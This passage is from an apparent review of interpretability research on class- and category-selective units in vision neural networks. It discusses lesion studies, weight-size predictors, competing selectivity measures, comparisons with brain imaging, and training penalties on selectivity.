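The two groups also studied different networks. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, but the basic AlexNet in the reply did not have it. Both groups found that batch normalization spreads class information more evenly over units, so its absence from the basic AlexNet may explain some of the difference between their results.

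### Selectivity for features

Morcos and colleagues had left open whether a unit's selectivity for features, as opposed to classes, predicts its importance. It seems to for one simple feature, the angle of an edge. According to *Selectivity considered harmful*, Ukita found in 2018 that removing units with a strong preference for edges at one angle hurt accuracy more than removing units with a weak preference. Edges help the network recognize many classes, so losing them lowers even the overall accuracy.

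*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) gives less support to the importance of selective units. It studied a different kind of network, a masked autoencoder, which is a vision transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The researchers identified units that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise common in radar images. They restored the activations of 36 of these units, but the reconstructed image did not improve. A unit can therefore respond reliably to noise without being where the noise damages the output. This result does not conflict with Ukita's, because Ukita's lesions test whether the network needs its selective units, not whether changing them is enough to repair the output.

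In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025), researchers first used gradients to estimate how much each unit in a vision transformer contributed to the answer. They found clusters of influential units, but they argue that scoring units individually overlooks joint effects and does not show how information passes from one layer to the next.

### Small networks and pairs of units

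Joint effects are easiest to see in a network small enough to test thoroughly. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained one on MNIST with only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second. It classified 94.6% of test digits correctly. They then removed each unit of the first hidden layer in turn. Five examples show how much the effects varied:

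| Unit removed | Loss of overall accuracy (points) | Effect on individual digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | Over 80 points lost on each of 1, 4, 7 and 9 |
| 3 | 25.4 | Accuracy on 5 rose by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Mainly affected some of the 1s, 6s and 9s |
| 19 | 11.6 | Affected 1 far more than any other digit |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Unit 19 is the easiest to describe, because removing it mostly affects a single digit, but removing unit 12 harms the network far more. Meyes and colleagues consider this consistent with the findings of Morcos and colleagues. The comparisons differ slightly, because Meyes and colleagues judged how specialized a unit was by the damage from its removal rather than by its activations. The result still illustrates why measuring overall damage favors general units, since removing a unit that serves four digits can harm the network more than removing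 one that serves a single digit.

The large effects also depend on the network's size. With only 20 units for ten digits, few units can have a substitute. In the much larger AlexNet, the most damaging single lesion lowered overall accuracy by less than 1 point. Single-unit lesions are therefore most informative in small networks, which are unlike the ones researchers most want to explain.

The gain on digit 5 shows that a unit can also lower accuracy on a class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also saw small gains for some classes in their networks, but found no meaningful connection between those classes and the units they removed. Accuracy for a class counts only the images in that class, so a gain doesn't necessarily mean the network has become better at telling classes apart. If removing a unit makes the network answer "5" more often, it will get more 5s right but also mistake more of the other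 digits for 5s.

Meyes and colleagues then removed units in pairs. Removing some pairs did more damage than the two separate lesions added together. For one pair, the network still classified more than half of the images of a 6 correctly after either lesion alone, but misclassified those same images when both units were missing.

Meyes and colleagues interpret such cases as redundancy, but the two units may carry different information. If one responds to the loop of a 6 and the other to the stem, and either is enough for the right answer, removing one or both would affect accuracy exactly as if the units were copies. To tell whether they are copies, researchers would have to compare what the units respond to, or test them on images with only a loop or only a stem.

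*Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, a follow-up study by the same group, compared activations with lesion effects in small convolutional networks. For each unit, the researchers calculated the usual class selectivity index and a similar index that uses changes in class accuracy instead of mean activations. The second index is high if removing the unit affects one class much more than the others.

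The researchers drew maps of all the units, colored by each measure. In the network trained on pictures of clothing, the units most active for a class were often not the ones most selective for it, and the lesion effects followed a third pattern. They concluded that no single measure is enough to show how important a unit is, whether it is the strength of the unit's activations, their selectivity, or the effect of removing the unit. This conclusion rests largely on how the maps look, so it is hard to judge how strongly the measures disagree. The researchers also note that a damaging lesion does not show whether the unit matters by itself or is part of a longer path through the network that the lesion interrupts.

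### Weight size as a predictor of importance

Class selectivity predicts overall damage poorly. The sum of the absolute values of a unit's incoming weights predicts it better. For example, weights of 2 and −1 give a sum of 3. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that this sum was related to both the overall damage and the drop in the most damaged class. Barrett and colleagues describe it as one of the best signals in research on pruning, which means removing parts of a network to make it smaller and faster. Morcos and colleagues found that the sum was unrelated to class selectivity on ImageNet and negatively related to it on CIFAR-10, which fits their view that selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

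A plausible reason is that large weights tend to produce large activations, so removing the unit changes more of the next layer's input. But the total covers only incoming weights, and a unit with large incoming weights can still be useless if the next layer gives its output a weight near zero. Even a perfect predictor of damage would not explain the network, because the size of a unit's weights does not show what the unit responds to, such as beds or waterfalls.

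Meyes and colleagues looked instead at how much training had changed each unit's weights, using a standard statistical test to compare the distribution of its incoming weights before and after training. Across 400 units in 20 further networks, removing a unit generally did more damage the more its distribution had changed. In the original network, the four units whose removal had negligible effects were also the four whose distributions had not changed significantly. A unit that training hardly altered has probably learned little. But the test can miss some learning, because rearranging the same weights among different pixels would change what a unit responds to without changing their distribution.

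Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) question the link between weight size and importance in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* Their "neurons" are single weights (individual connections), whereas a convolutional unit has many weights. They ranked all the weights in a network by absolute size, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. Only about 25% of the weights in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other.

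Unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%, so size does predict importance to some extent. The method also makes a low overlap likely in large networks. Chen and colleagues' test sets contain 6,000 images, so accuracy can change only in steps of one image, while ResNet-18 has over 11 million weights. A great many weights must therefore tie, and much of their order depends on chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking is noisy for large networks and most reliable for small ones. The overlap was 42% in a small network that they trained on charts of futures prices, though that network was right only about 55% of the time.

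In a second experiment, they changed a tenth of the weights at a time. Adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth of the weights in a ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth. Multiplying or dividing the weights gave even larger differences, but these operations change large weights more than small ones, so adding a fixed amount is a fairer comparison.

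They also held a tenth of the weights at zero while they retrained the rest. After they removed the largest tenth from either ResNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed near chance (10%), but the network largely recovered when they removed any other tenth. When they divided the largest tenth into narrower bands, the lasting damage came from a band around the top 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the network may fail to recover partly because it has lost too much capacity. The number of missing weights cannot be the whole reason, since every tenth contains the same number of weights. They also don't report how much the results vary between runs, so the exact location of the critical band is uncertain.

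These results are consistent with the finding about whole units. Many moderate weights can give a unit a large total even if none of them is among the network's largest, and removing one connection leaves the unit's other connections in place.

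## Removing groups of units chosen for what they respond to

Removing one unit from a large network rarely does much damage, partly because other units may carry the same information. Researchers can address this by removing units in groups, as Bau and colleagues did in the last convolutional layer of the VGG-16 scene classifier they had dissected.

### The units behind "ski resort"

They first removed each unit alone and measured how far this lowered the network's balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from all other scenes. The four most damaging removals were of units that network dissection had matched with snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed the highest-ranked units together, without retraining the network:

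| Units left in the layer | Balanced accuracy, "ski resort" | Accuracy, all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Removing 20 units, 4% of the layer, nearly abolished the network's ability to recognize ski resorts. The share it recognized fell from about 63% to about 7%, assuming it almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort. The other classes lost little accuracy. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points, and "ski resort," as one class in 365, can account for at most 0.27 of them, so the rest lost at least 0.4 points on average.

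These lesions show that the 20 units are necessary as a group, but not that each one is. Keeping only those 20 units in the layer tests whether they are sufficient for recognizing ski resorts. They largely are, although the other layers are intact and contribute too. The balanced accuracy of 77.7% is also ambiguous, as the airplane unit's was. The network might recognize 55% of ski resorts with no false alarms, or recognize 90% but also label about a third of all other scenes as ski resorts. The second possibility is a real concern because the network's overall accuracy is 2.1%, which means it misclassifies almost everything else.

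To guard against units ranking highly by chance, Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them on images the network had not seen. They also repeated the experiment for every class. Removing a class's top 20 units lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Classes share many of their top 20 units. The top-20 lists for the 365 classes have 7,300 places in total and only 512 units to fill them, so the average unit appears in about 14 lists. Bau and colleagues found that each class depends on a different combination of units, and that units important to many classes tended to match a nameable concept better than units important to one class or none.

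Bau and colleagues chose the units by the damage their removal caused and looked up their labels afterward. This limits what the example shows about snow and trees, because almost any outdoor concept would have seemed a sensible part of a ski resort.

Adversarial attacks, which make a network give a wrong answer by changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice, provided some further support. One attack that changed the network's answer from "ski resort" to "bedroom" lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree units and raised those of units for beds, sofas and people's heads. Over 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones the lesions had ranked as important to the original class or the new one. Some agreement is unavoidable, since an attack has to change activations that affect the answer, but the ranking was consistent with the results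 of a different kind of intervention.

### Trees and doors in an image generator

With a generator, Bau and colleagues did choose units by their labels. A generator's units are active before the image exists, so a "tree" unit is active where a tree will appear, not in response to one. Their network had learned to generate pictures of church exteriors. They ranked the 512 units of one layer by how well each matched trees, then set the top 20 to zero.

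Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. In the examples shown, the buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. This is better evidence about the units' role than the ski resort result, because the label predicted what would change and what would not. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units also contribute to trees.

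They also did the reverse, forcing 20 "door" units to a high activation at a chosen position. This produced a door on the wall of a building, especially over an existing window, and the door's size and style suited the building. In a tree or in the sky, it produced almost nothing. This dependence on context comes from how later layers combine the door units with the others, and a catalog of what each unit matches would not have revealed it.

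### Borrowing the localizer from brain imaging

To choose which brain regions to study, neuroscientists who use imaging usually show a volunteer a standard set of pictures, called a localizer, and mark the regions that respond more to one category, such as faces, than to others. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, applied the same procedure to a network and then lesioned the selected units.

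Their network was an AlexNet that had learned from ImageNet's photographs without labels. It was trained to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, while keeping the output's dimensions as independent of one another as possible. The localizer found units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and written words in every layer. This training doesn't teach a network to classify images, so the researchers added a classifier that predicts ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the last layer. On average, the correct class was among the classifier's top five predictions for 61.5% of images.

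They then set all the face-selective units to zero, throughout the network, and measured the change for every class. They did the same for the other three groups:

| Units removed | Classes that suffered most |
|---|---|
| Face-selective | Dog breeds; objects often pictured with people, such as seat belts and cradles |
| Body-selective | Animals; clothing |
| Scene-selective | Places; large objects |
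| Word-selective | Insects; padlocks, wallets and dust jackets |

The face lesion lowered top-five accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten classes it affected most. Removing the scene-selective units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. The other groups showed similar contrasts. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from one lesion was almost unrelated to the damage from another (average correlation 0.02).

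Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the damage on another. This precaution was missing from the study of the bed unit. The units were also selected independently of the test images, because the localizer pictures did not come from ImageNet.

The more a class activated a group of units in the intact network, the more accuracy on that class fell after the group was removed. The average correlation was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation in damage. Removing equally large random groups from the same layers gave a correlation near zero. The relation held for face units when the researchers used another definition of selectivity, removed only the top 1% of face units in each layer, or lesioned only one layer.

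Part of this relation follows from how ablation works. If a group of units is already at zero for images of a class, setting it to zero changes nothing for that class. The random control is also weaker than it seems. It matches the number of units but not how active they are, and silencing a more active group removes more activity.

Prince and colleagues also tested more directly what the units do, by silencing the face units in only the first five layers and recording activations in the sixth. Those activations fell much more for faces than for the other categories. The face units in different layers are therefore parts of a connected route, and silencing them affects activity inside the network as well as its answers.

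Still, "face-selective" describes how the researchers found the units and may not describe their role in the network. ImageNet has no class for faces, and the network lost its ability to recognize dog breeds when these units were removed. The units might respond to something human and dog faces share, such as two dark eyes above a nose, or to rounded shapes more generally. The difference between label and role is even clearer for the word-selective units. Removing them hurt the recognition of insects, possibly because letters and insects both consist of thin lines, as Prince and colleagues suggest, or because ImageNet contains little text.

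In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took an existing transformer that handles images, sound and text, and trained it further so that units with similar responses sit near each other on an imaginary sheet, as neurons do in the cortex. When they suppressed the top 10% of face-selective units in the vision part, the model could identify almost no faces but kept most of its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories left face identification almost intact.

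AlKhamissi and colleagues also pushed face units toward their "face" response instead of silencing them. When they did this to 15% of the units, the model output "face" for nearly every picture. They conclude that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. The comparison with other category-selective groups supports necessity well. Sufficiency needs the same qualification as the doors, because making a model output "face" for a picture of a chair does not show that it recognizes real faces in the same way. Pushing the body, scene and object units toward their own responses had much weaker effects, so faces may be an unusually clear case.

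### What a double dissociation shows about a network

Prince and colleagues' results for the face and scene units show a double dissociation, whereas the macaque experiment on face patch ML showed only half of this pattern. The full pattern rules out the explanation that some classes are simply easier to damage.

A double dissociation can arise even if the network has no separate modules. Suppose a network recognizes dogs with units A and B, and cars with units A and C. Each unit adds 2 to a class score, and the network recognizes a class when its score is above 3. Removing B stops the network from recognizing dogs but not cars, and removing C does the opposite. Removing A would stop it from recognizing either. The double dissociation shows only that recognizing dogs and recognizing cars do not depend on exactly the same units.

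Prince and colleagues built no separate pathways into their network, and they describe the selective groups as facets of one shared code. Conversely, Béna and Goodman (2025) found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that dividing small, precisely controlled artificial networks into modules does not in general make the modules specialize. Specialization appeared mainly when the network had few resources and the features of its environment were separable. How a network is wired is therefore a separate question from how its parts divide the work, and a lesion study addresses the second question.

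### Units for individual faces and for emotions

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, looked for units that distinguish one person's face from another's. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to a VGG-16 network trained to recognize faces and sorted the identity-selective units into those that responded to a single person and those that responded to several.

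A decoder trained on the identity-selective units could tell people apart, even in a new set of celebrities and in cartoon versions of the photographs. A decoder trained on the remaining units could not. By this measure the selective units carry nearly all the information about identity. Lesions gave a less dramatic picture:

| Units removed from every layer | Effect on identity recognition |
|---|---|
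| Single-person units | Similar to removing a random 10% of all units |
| Several-person units | Little change |
| Both kinds | Similar to removing a random 30% of all units |

The two kinds of unit can partly stand in for each other, as pairs of units did in Meyes and colleagues' small network. Removing the single-person units is worse than removing the same number at random if they make up much less than 10% of the network, but no worse than average if they make up about 10%. Testing which is true requires a random control that removes the same number of units.

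Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of the lesions with a decoder on each layer's activations. This method measures how much information about identity survived, but not how much of it the network uses.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, used random groups of equal size. They studied a VGG-16 trained to recognize objects and looked for units that respond most to pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures. To count as selective, a unit had to prefer the same kind of picture in two separate collections. They replaced the network's output layer with one trained to recognize a single emotion, such as unpleasant versus everything else.

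The network's score for each emotion was its F1. For unpleasant pictures, F1 combines the share of the network's "unpleasant" answers that are right with the share of unpleasant pictures it labels "unpleasant". Removing the units selective for an emotion reduced the score for that emotion by 20% to 80%, while removing random units had almost no effect. The largest drop, from 0.62 to 0.13, was for unpleasant pictures in one collection. If about 60% of the "unpleasant" answers were still right, the lesioned network correctly labeled only about 7% of the unpleasant pictures.

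These figures are the largest drops in any layer, so they overstate the typical effect. The F1 score can also fall even if the remaining units still distinguish the pictures. The output layer learned to use activity in the lesioned units as evidence that a picture is unpleasant, so without that activity it may classify nearly every picture as "not unpleasant". Retraining only the output layer after the lesion would show whether the information is gone.

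Liu and colleagues also amplified the selective units, which raised the scores by 3% to 11%, whereas amplifying random units raised them little or lowered them. They chose the best strength of amplification for each layer, which makes small gains easier to find. Both the lesions and the amplification indicate that the network's answers depend on these units. Neither shows that the units represent emotion, because unpleasant pictures may share visible content, such as teeth or weapons, that a network trained on objects would detect anyway.

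### Informative units whose removal does little

The selective units mattered in all of these studies, but Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) show in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that this is not true of selective units in general. They compared the groups of units that are most useful to a decoder with the groups whose removal most harms the network's performance.

For a class such as "bookcase", they measured the selectivity of each unit in a layer as its average activation for bookcases minus its average for other classes. They also measured each unit's overall level of activation. They divided the units into four bands by selectivity and each band into four cells by activation, so that all 16 cells in a layer held the same number of units. They then trained a decoder on each cell and, separately, removed each cell from the network. They measured the damage by how many places the correct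 class fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 classes.

Decoders did best with groups of units that respond either more or less to the class than to other classes. Removing the groups that respond less had no effect on recognizing the class. The most damaging group to remove was usually the one with both the highest selectivity and the highest activation, and in AlexNet and VGG-16 removing it did far more damage than removing neighboring groups. When it was removed from one layer of AlexNet, "bookcase" dropped nearly 300 places in rank. For "junco", a kind of bird, the drop did not exceed 60 places in any layer.

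Hayne and colleagues found the pattern in all four networks they tested, though it was less sharp in ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, where other cells also mattered. They used 50 classes for AlexNet and only 8 for the others. They suggest that the pattern explains why Morcos and colleagues and Zhou, Sun and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and damage. Those studies ranked units by selectivity alone, which mixes highly active selective units with barely active ones.

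The results fit the distinction that Hu and colleagues draw between information that is present and information that a network uses. However, the method exaggerates the contrast. Hayne and colleagues measured damage only on images of the class in question. Units that respond less to bookcases have little activity to lose when a bookcase appears, so removing them can have little effect on the result. Those units may still keep the network from answering "bookcase" to pictures of other things, but this test would not detect that loss.

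Setting units to zero may also exaggerate the importance of high activation. Suppose one unit averages 1 for bookcases and 0 for everything else, and another averages 11 and 10. The two are equally selective by Hayne and colleagues' definition. But when the image shows a bookcase, setting the first unit to zero removes an average activation of 1, while setting the second to zero removes 11. Some of the extra damage from removing highly active units may therefore come from this larger change in activation. Holding each unit at its overall average activation instead would make the two lesions more equal.

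### Different measures, different units

How selective these same two units appear depends heavily on the definition of selectivity. On the class selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used, the first unit scores 1 and the second only 0.05.

*Selective Is Selective, or Not* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) compares four common measures of face selectivity. One requires a unit to respond about twice as strongly to faces as to other images. Another, called d′, divides the difference between the average responses to faces and to other images by how much the responses vary. The other two are statistical tests of whether the difference could be due to chance. A unit that responds only slightly more to faces, but does so very reliably, fails the first measure and passes the others.

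They applied the measures to a VGG-16 trained to recognize both faces and objects. When they treated each position in a feature map separately, up to 20% of positions counted as face-selective under the ratio measure, compared with at most 3% under the others. When they treated each filter as a whole, d′ gave the highest share, with up to 35% of filters counted as face-selective.

Lado and Dobs then ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer by the damage from removing them. None of the measures came close to reproducing this ranking. The ratio measure did best, but its correlation with the ranking was only 0.29 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation. Yet when they trained decoders to tell people apart using 96 filters chosen by each measure, all four sets did about equally well. A decoder's success is therefore weak evidence that a measure has found the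 filters the network needs.

Prince and colleagues also tried two definitions, a statistical test and a two-to-one ratio, and got similar lesion results for faces with both. This is compatible with Lado and Dobs's findings. Two measures can rank individual units differently and still select large groups that behave alike, especially if many units carry overlapping information, so the choice of measure matters more for claims about particular units than about a whole group.

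Which units count as selective also depends on the images used to choose them. Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, picked out face and scene units with one set of images and checked them on two others. In the last layer of eight self-supervised networks, the preferences were consistent across image sets, and about 3.6% of units were reliably face-selective. In earlier layers the preferences were not consistent, so a researcher with a single image set could have lesioned "face units" that would not have qualified with other images. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* argues for a standard set of measures so that researchers can at least compare selectivity across networks.

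### Predicting the brain is a separate question

Researchers also use category-selective units to model the brain, where "necessary" instead means necessary for predicting brain responses. In a conference abstract, *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used a standard brain-imaging localizer to look for category-selective units in 35 networks. Every trained network contained them, but lesion tests showed that they were neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting how the corresponding regions of the human brain respond.

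This is consistent with the lesion studies above. Prince and colleagues tested whether a network can still recognize dogs without its face-selective units, while Dipani and Ratan Murty tested whether researchers can still predict activity in the brain's face area without them. A unit can matter a great deal to the network yet add nothing to the prediction when the activity of other units is correlated with that of the same brain region.

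Whether the matching selective units are needed to predict a brain region's responses also depends on how researchers link the network to the brain. Brain regions for faces and scenes often respond in opposite ways, so an ordinary regression can predict the face area's responses from scene-selective units by giving them negative weights. Prince and colleagues found that every group of selective units predicted every region reasonably well if negative weights were allowed. But when they allowed only a few weights, all positive, the group selective for a region's own category was nearly always the best predictor.

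The two teams also judge similar numbers differently. Both used the responses of eight people to the same 515 photographs. Prince and colleagues reached an average correlation of 0.58 between face units and one part of the face area, and 0.69 between scene units and a scene area. They regard these results as a success. Dipani and Ratan Murty report a median of 0.56 over nine regions, but compare it with the 0.71 reached when one person's brain responses are used to predict another's. On a stricter measure, based on whether the same pairs of images produce similar patterns, the medians were 0.21 for networks and 0.47 for people. They also list specific failures, such as that the networks' face units did not reproduce the human face area's roughly equal response to human and animal faces.

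Janini and Cichy reach a more favorable conclusion with a different test. They measured the brain responses of 32 people to 40 kinds of image, including curved and angular objects, animals, and large and small things. The average responses of the networks' face units correlated at 0.73 with those of the face area, and the scene units at 0.93 with those of the scene area. The scene correlation was still 0.83 when the images included no scenes. Averaging over the roughly 130 examples of each kind removes the differences between individual photographs that Dipani and Ratan Murty took into account. The networks may match the broad preferences of these regions and still miss much of the detail.

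In a small demonstration, *Representation with a capital ‘R’* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle) fitted two models to the responses of one person's face area, both using the same layer of AlexNet. One was an ordinary regression, and the other allowed only a few weights, all positive. The two predicted new responses about equally well. For each model, the paper then removed the 1% of units with the largest weights and recorded which ImageNet classes the network could no longer recognize. The two patterns of damage correlated at only 0.149. With the positive weights, the worst-affected classes included trombones and balance beams, whose photographs often contain faces. With the ordinary regression, they included container ships and poles.

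## Changing selectivity through training

Lesioning a unit shows how much a trained network relies on it, but not whether training had to produce such a unit. Researchers can test this by changing the training to make units more or less selective while the rest of the network adapts. If a network with less selective units classifies as well as an ordinary one, then classifying that well does not require such selective units, though the ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has.

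### A penalty on class selectivity

Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos ran this experiment in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They added the class selectivity index to the loss, the error measure that training reduces:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here μ_SI is the network's mean selectivity, computed by averaging the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units don't dominate. The average excludes the output layer, whose units have to be class-selective. A negative α penalizes selectivity and a positive α rewards it, with a strength set by the size of α. With α = −1, lowering the mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the selectivity term of the loss by 0.13, so training favors this change as long as it raises the classification loss by less than 0.13.

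They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting. ResNet18 learned from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of images 64 pixels wide, while ResNet20 and a version of VGG16 learned from CIFAR-10. These are some of the results of penalizing selectivity:

| Network and dataset | Mean selectivity without penalty | Mean selectivity with penalty | Change in test accuracy (points) |
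|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | About 0.07 | −0.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 |

A unit with a score of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to its preferred class as to the others, while a unit with a score of 0.01 responds only 2% more strongly. So ResNet20 could lose nearly all its class selectivity and still classify almost as well.

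ResNet18's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet rose most at α = −1, from 51.57% to 53.60%. The conference version of *Selectivity considered harmful* also reports a gain of 1 point for ResNet50 on that dataset. Neither network trained on CIFAR-10 improved, so the evidence that ordinary levels of selectivity are harmful comes from a single dataset. Tiny ImageNet left about 450 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. With so few images, many kinds of penalty can improve accuracy by keeping a network from fitting accidental details. Penalizing an unrelated property would help show whether low selectivity itself caused the gain. Whatever the cause, selectivity could be greatly reduced on both datasets with little loss of accuracy.

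### Where the class information went

A unit with a low index can still carry information about classes. If a unit's activations all rise by the same amount, the index falls, but the next layer can subtract that amount. Leavitt and Morcos also measured the share of each unit's top-activating images that belong to a single class. This share depends only on how the unit ranks the images, so adding a constant would not change it. The share fell too, which suggests that the penalty did more than raise the units' activations.

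The information could also have moved into combinations of units, which can be highly selective even when the individual units are not. Suppose one unit averages 3 for dogs and 2 for cats, and another averages 2 for dogs and 3 for cats. Each has an index of only 0.2. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. Adding 1 to both values makes them 2 and 0, which gives an index of 1, the maximum.

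Leavitt and Morcos tested in two ways whether the selectivity penalty had only rotated class information away from single units. They first used canonical correlation analysis, which compares two networks by finding the combinations of units that correlate most strongly between them. Rotating a layer's activations does not affect this comparison, so if the penalty had done nothing else, a penalized network would be about as similar to an ordinary one as to another penalized one. Penalized networks were significantly less similar to ordinary networks than to each other, at every penalty strength in ResNet20 and at all but the weakest in ResNet18. The penalty therefore did more than rotate the activations, but this difference does not show that the penalized networks had less class information.

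In the other, more direct check, they searched each layer for the rotation that made the resulting directions as class-selective as possible, then tested it on new images. They recovered less selectivity this way as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty also reduced selectivity in combinations of units.

In the last two convolutional layers, however, the recoverable selectivity was about the same regardless of the penalty's strength. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that proximity to the output layer may limit the penalty's effect. The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations it receives, so an accurate network needs directions that separate the classes by that point, but single units do not have to line up with them. The experiment shows that networks can do without class-selective units, but not that they can do without class-selective directions near the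 output.

### Rewarding selectivity

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in all the networks. For ResNet18, the drop was significant even at the smallest α tested, 0.1, and accuracy was about 25% at α = 5.

Accuracy dropped more steeply in ResNet20, where Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations for the drop. Rewarding selectivity left many units "dead", meaning they stayed at zero for every image. Replacing the units' activation function with one that lets weak negative signals through eliminated the dead units, but accuracy still collapsed. A unit can also score high on selectivity by responding to only a handful of images. But at α = 0.7, when accuracy had already fallen by 5 points, most units still responded to over 80% of the images.

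These results are evidence against the idea that more selective units make a better classifier. They are weaker evidence about whether a selective unit in an ordinary network is useful, because the reward pushes every layer toward class selectivity, including early layers, where units normally respond to edges and textures that many classes share.

### Early layers and early training

When Leavitt and Morcos penalized selectivity in only the first three layers, accuracy rose in ResNet18 and hardly changed in ResNet20. When they penalized only the last three, ResNet18 gained less than half a point at best, and ResNet20 got worse. They conclude that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers. The lesion results from 2018 are consistent with this, since the selective units whose removal did less damage than average were in early layers. But even in the last three layers,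 rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy immediately.

The timing of the penalty may also matter. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers all did worse when penalized for class selectivity from the start of training than when penalized only from epoch 5 onward (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The paper infers that class selectivity is important early in training, even if a finished network can do without it.

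A different explanation is that any strong penalty disrupts training most at the beginning, when the weights are still close to random. For the two smaller networks, α was −20, far from the −1 that worked best for Leavitt and Morcos. Leavitt and Morcos also got similar results whether they raised their penalty gradually over the first epochs or applied it in full from the start. It is therefore plausible, but not settled, that early selectivity is important.

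### Batch normalization and dropout

Two common training techniques change selectivity without targeting it. One of them, batch normalization, rescales activations during training. Morcos and colleagues trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with and without it. Units in the networks with batch normalization were much less class-selective but had more mutual information with the class, so the typical unit distinguished among more classes. Some of this increase may reflect fewer dead units, which carry no information and were common in the networks without batch normalization. The networks with batch normalization also kept their accuracy much longer as the researchers removed units in random order.

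Dropout silences randomly chosen units at each training step, so the network learns to work when some are missing. Morcos and colleagues used dropout of 10%, 20% and 30% on MNIST, training some networks on the correct labels and others on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. All the networks tolerated lesions up to the share of units that dropout had silenced. Beyond that point, the networks trained on shuffled labels deteriorated much faster than the others. Morcos and colleagues suggest that dropout may lead a memorizing network to store just enough copies of the same information to withstand the loss of units during training.

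Zhou, Sun and colleagues applied batch normalization and dropout to the AlexNet trained on Places and measured the largest drop in accuracy for any class when they removed a unit. Batch normalization made these drops smaller while leaving overall accuracy about the same. Dropout, which silenced half of the units in the last convolutional layer at each step, made the drops in that layer much smaller but lowered overall accuracy by 2 points. With dropout, far fewer units matched a nameable concept in network dissection. But removing units from the preceding layer reduced accuracy on individual classes more than it did without dropout, so the specialization had partly moved to that earlier layer.

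The damage from removing a "bed" unit thus depends on the network's training as well as on what bedrooms look like. These techniques also change much else about training, so Leavitt and Morcos prefer to control selectivity directly.

### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Units can be selective before a network is trained. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNets random weights and showed them gray-scale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They treated each position in a feature map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer.

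Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 positions per network responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures. At the threshold used (p < 0.001), chance would produce about 22. These positions also preferred faces in four new sets of pictures. They responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they were not just detecting eyes or skin texture.

Baek and colleagues then synthesized images that strongly activate these positions, using two methods. One used a generator trained on photographs, so the face could have come from the generator. The other built an image from bright and dark blobs, without a generator. Both produced face-like images, so a face-like synthetic image is not evidence that a network has learned about faces.

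The random network also had positions that preferred objects other than faces. In one analysis, 772 positions preferred horns, compared with 465 for faces. With ImageNet pictures, Baek and colleagues found selective positions for 39 of the 1,000 classes. Classes whose images produced similar activations in the random network tended to have more selective positions. This suggests that selectivity arises when the pictures in a category share a layout of light and dark that some of the network's many random patterns happen to fit.

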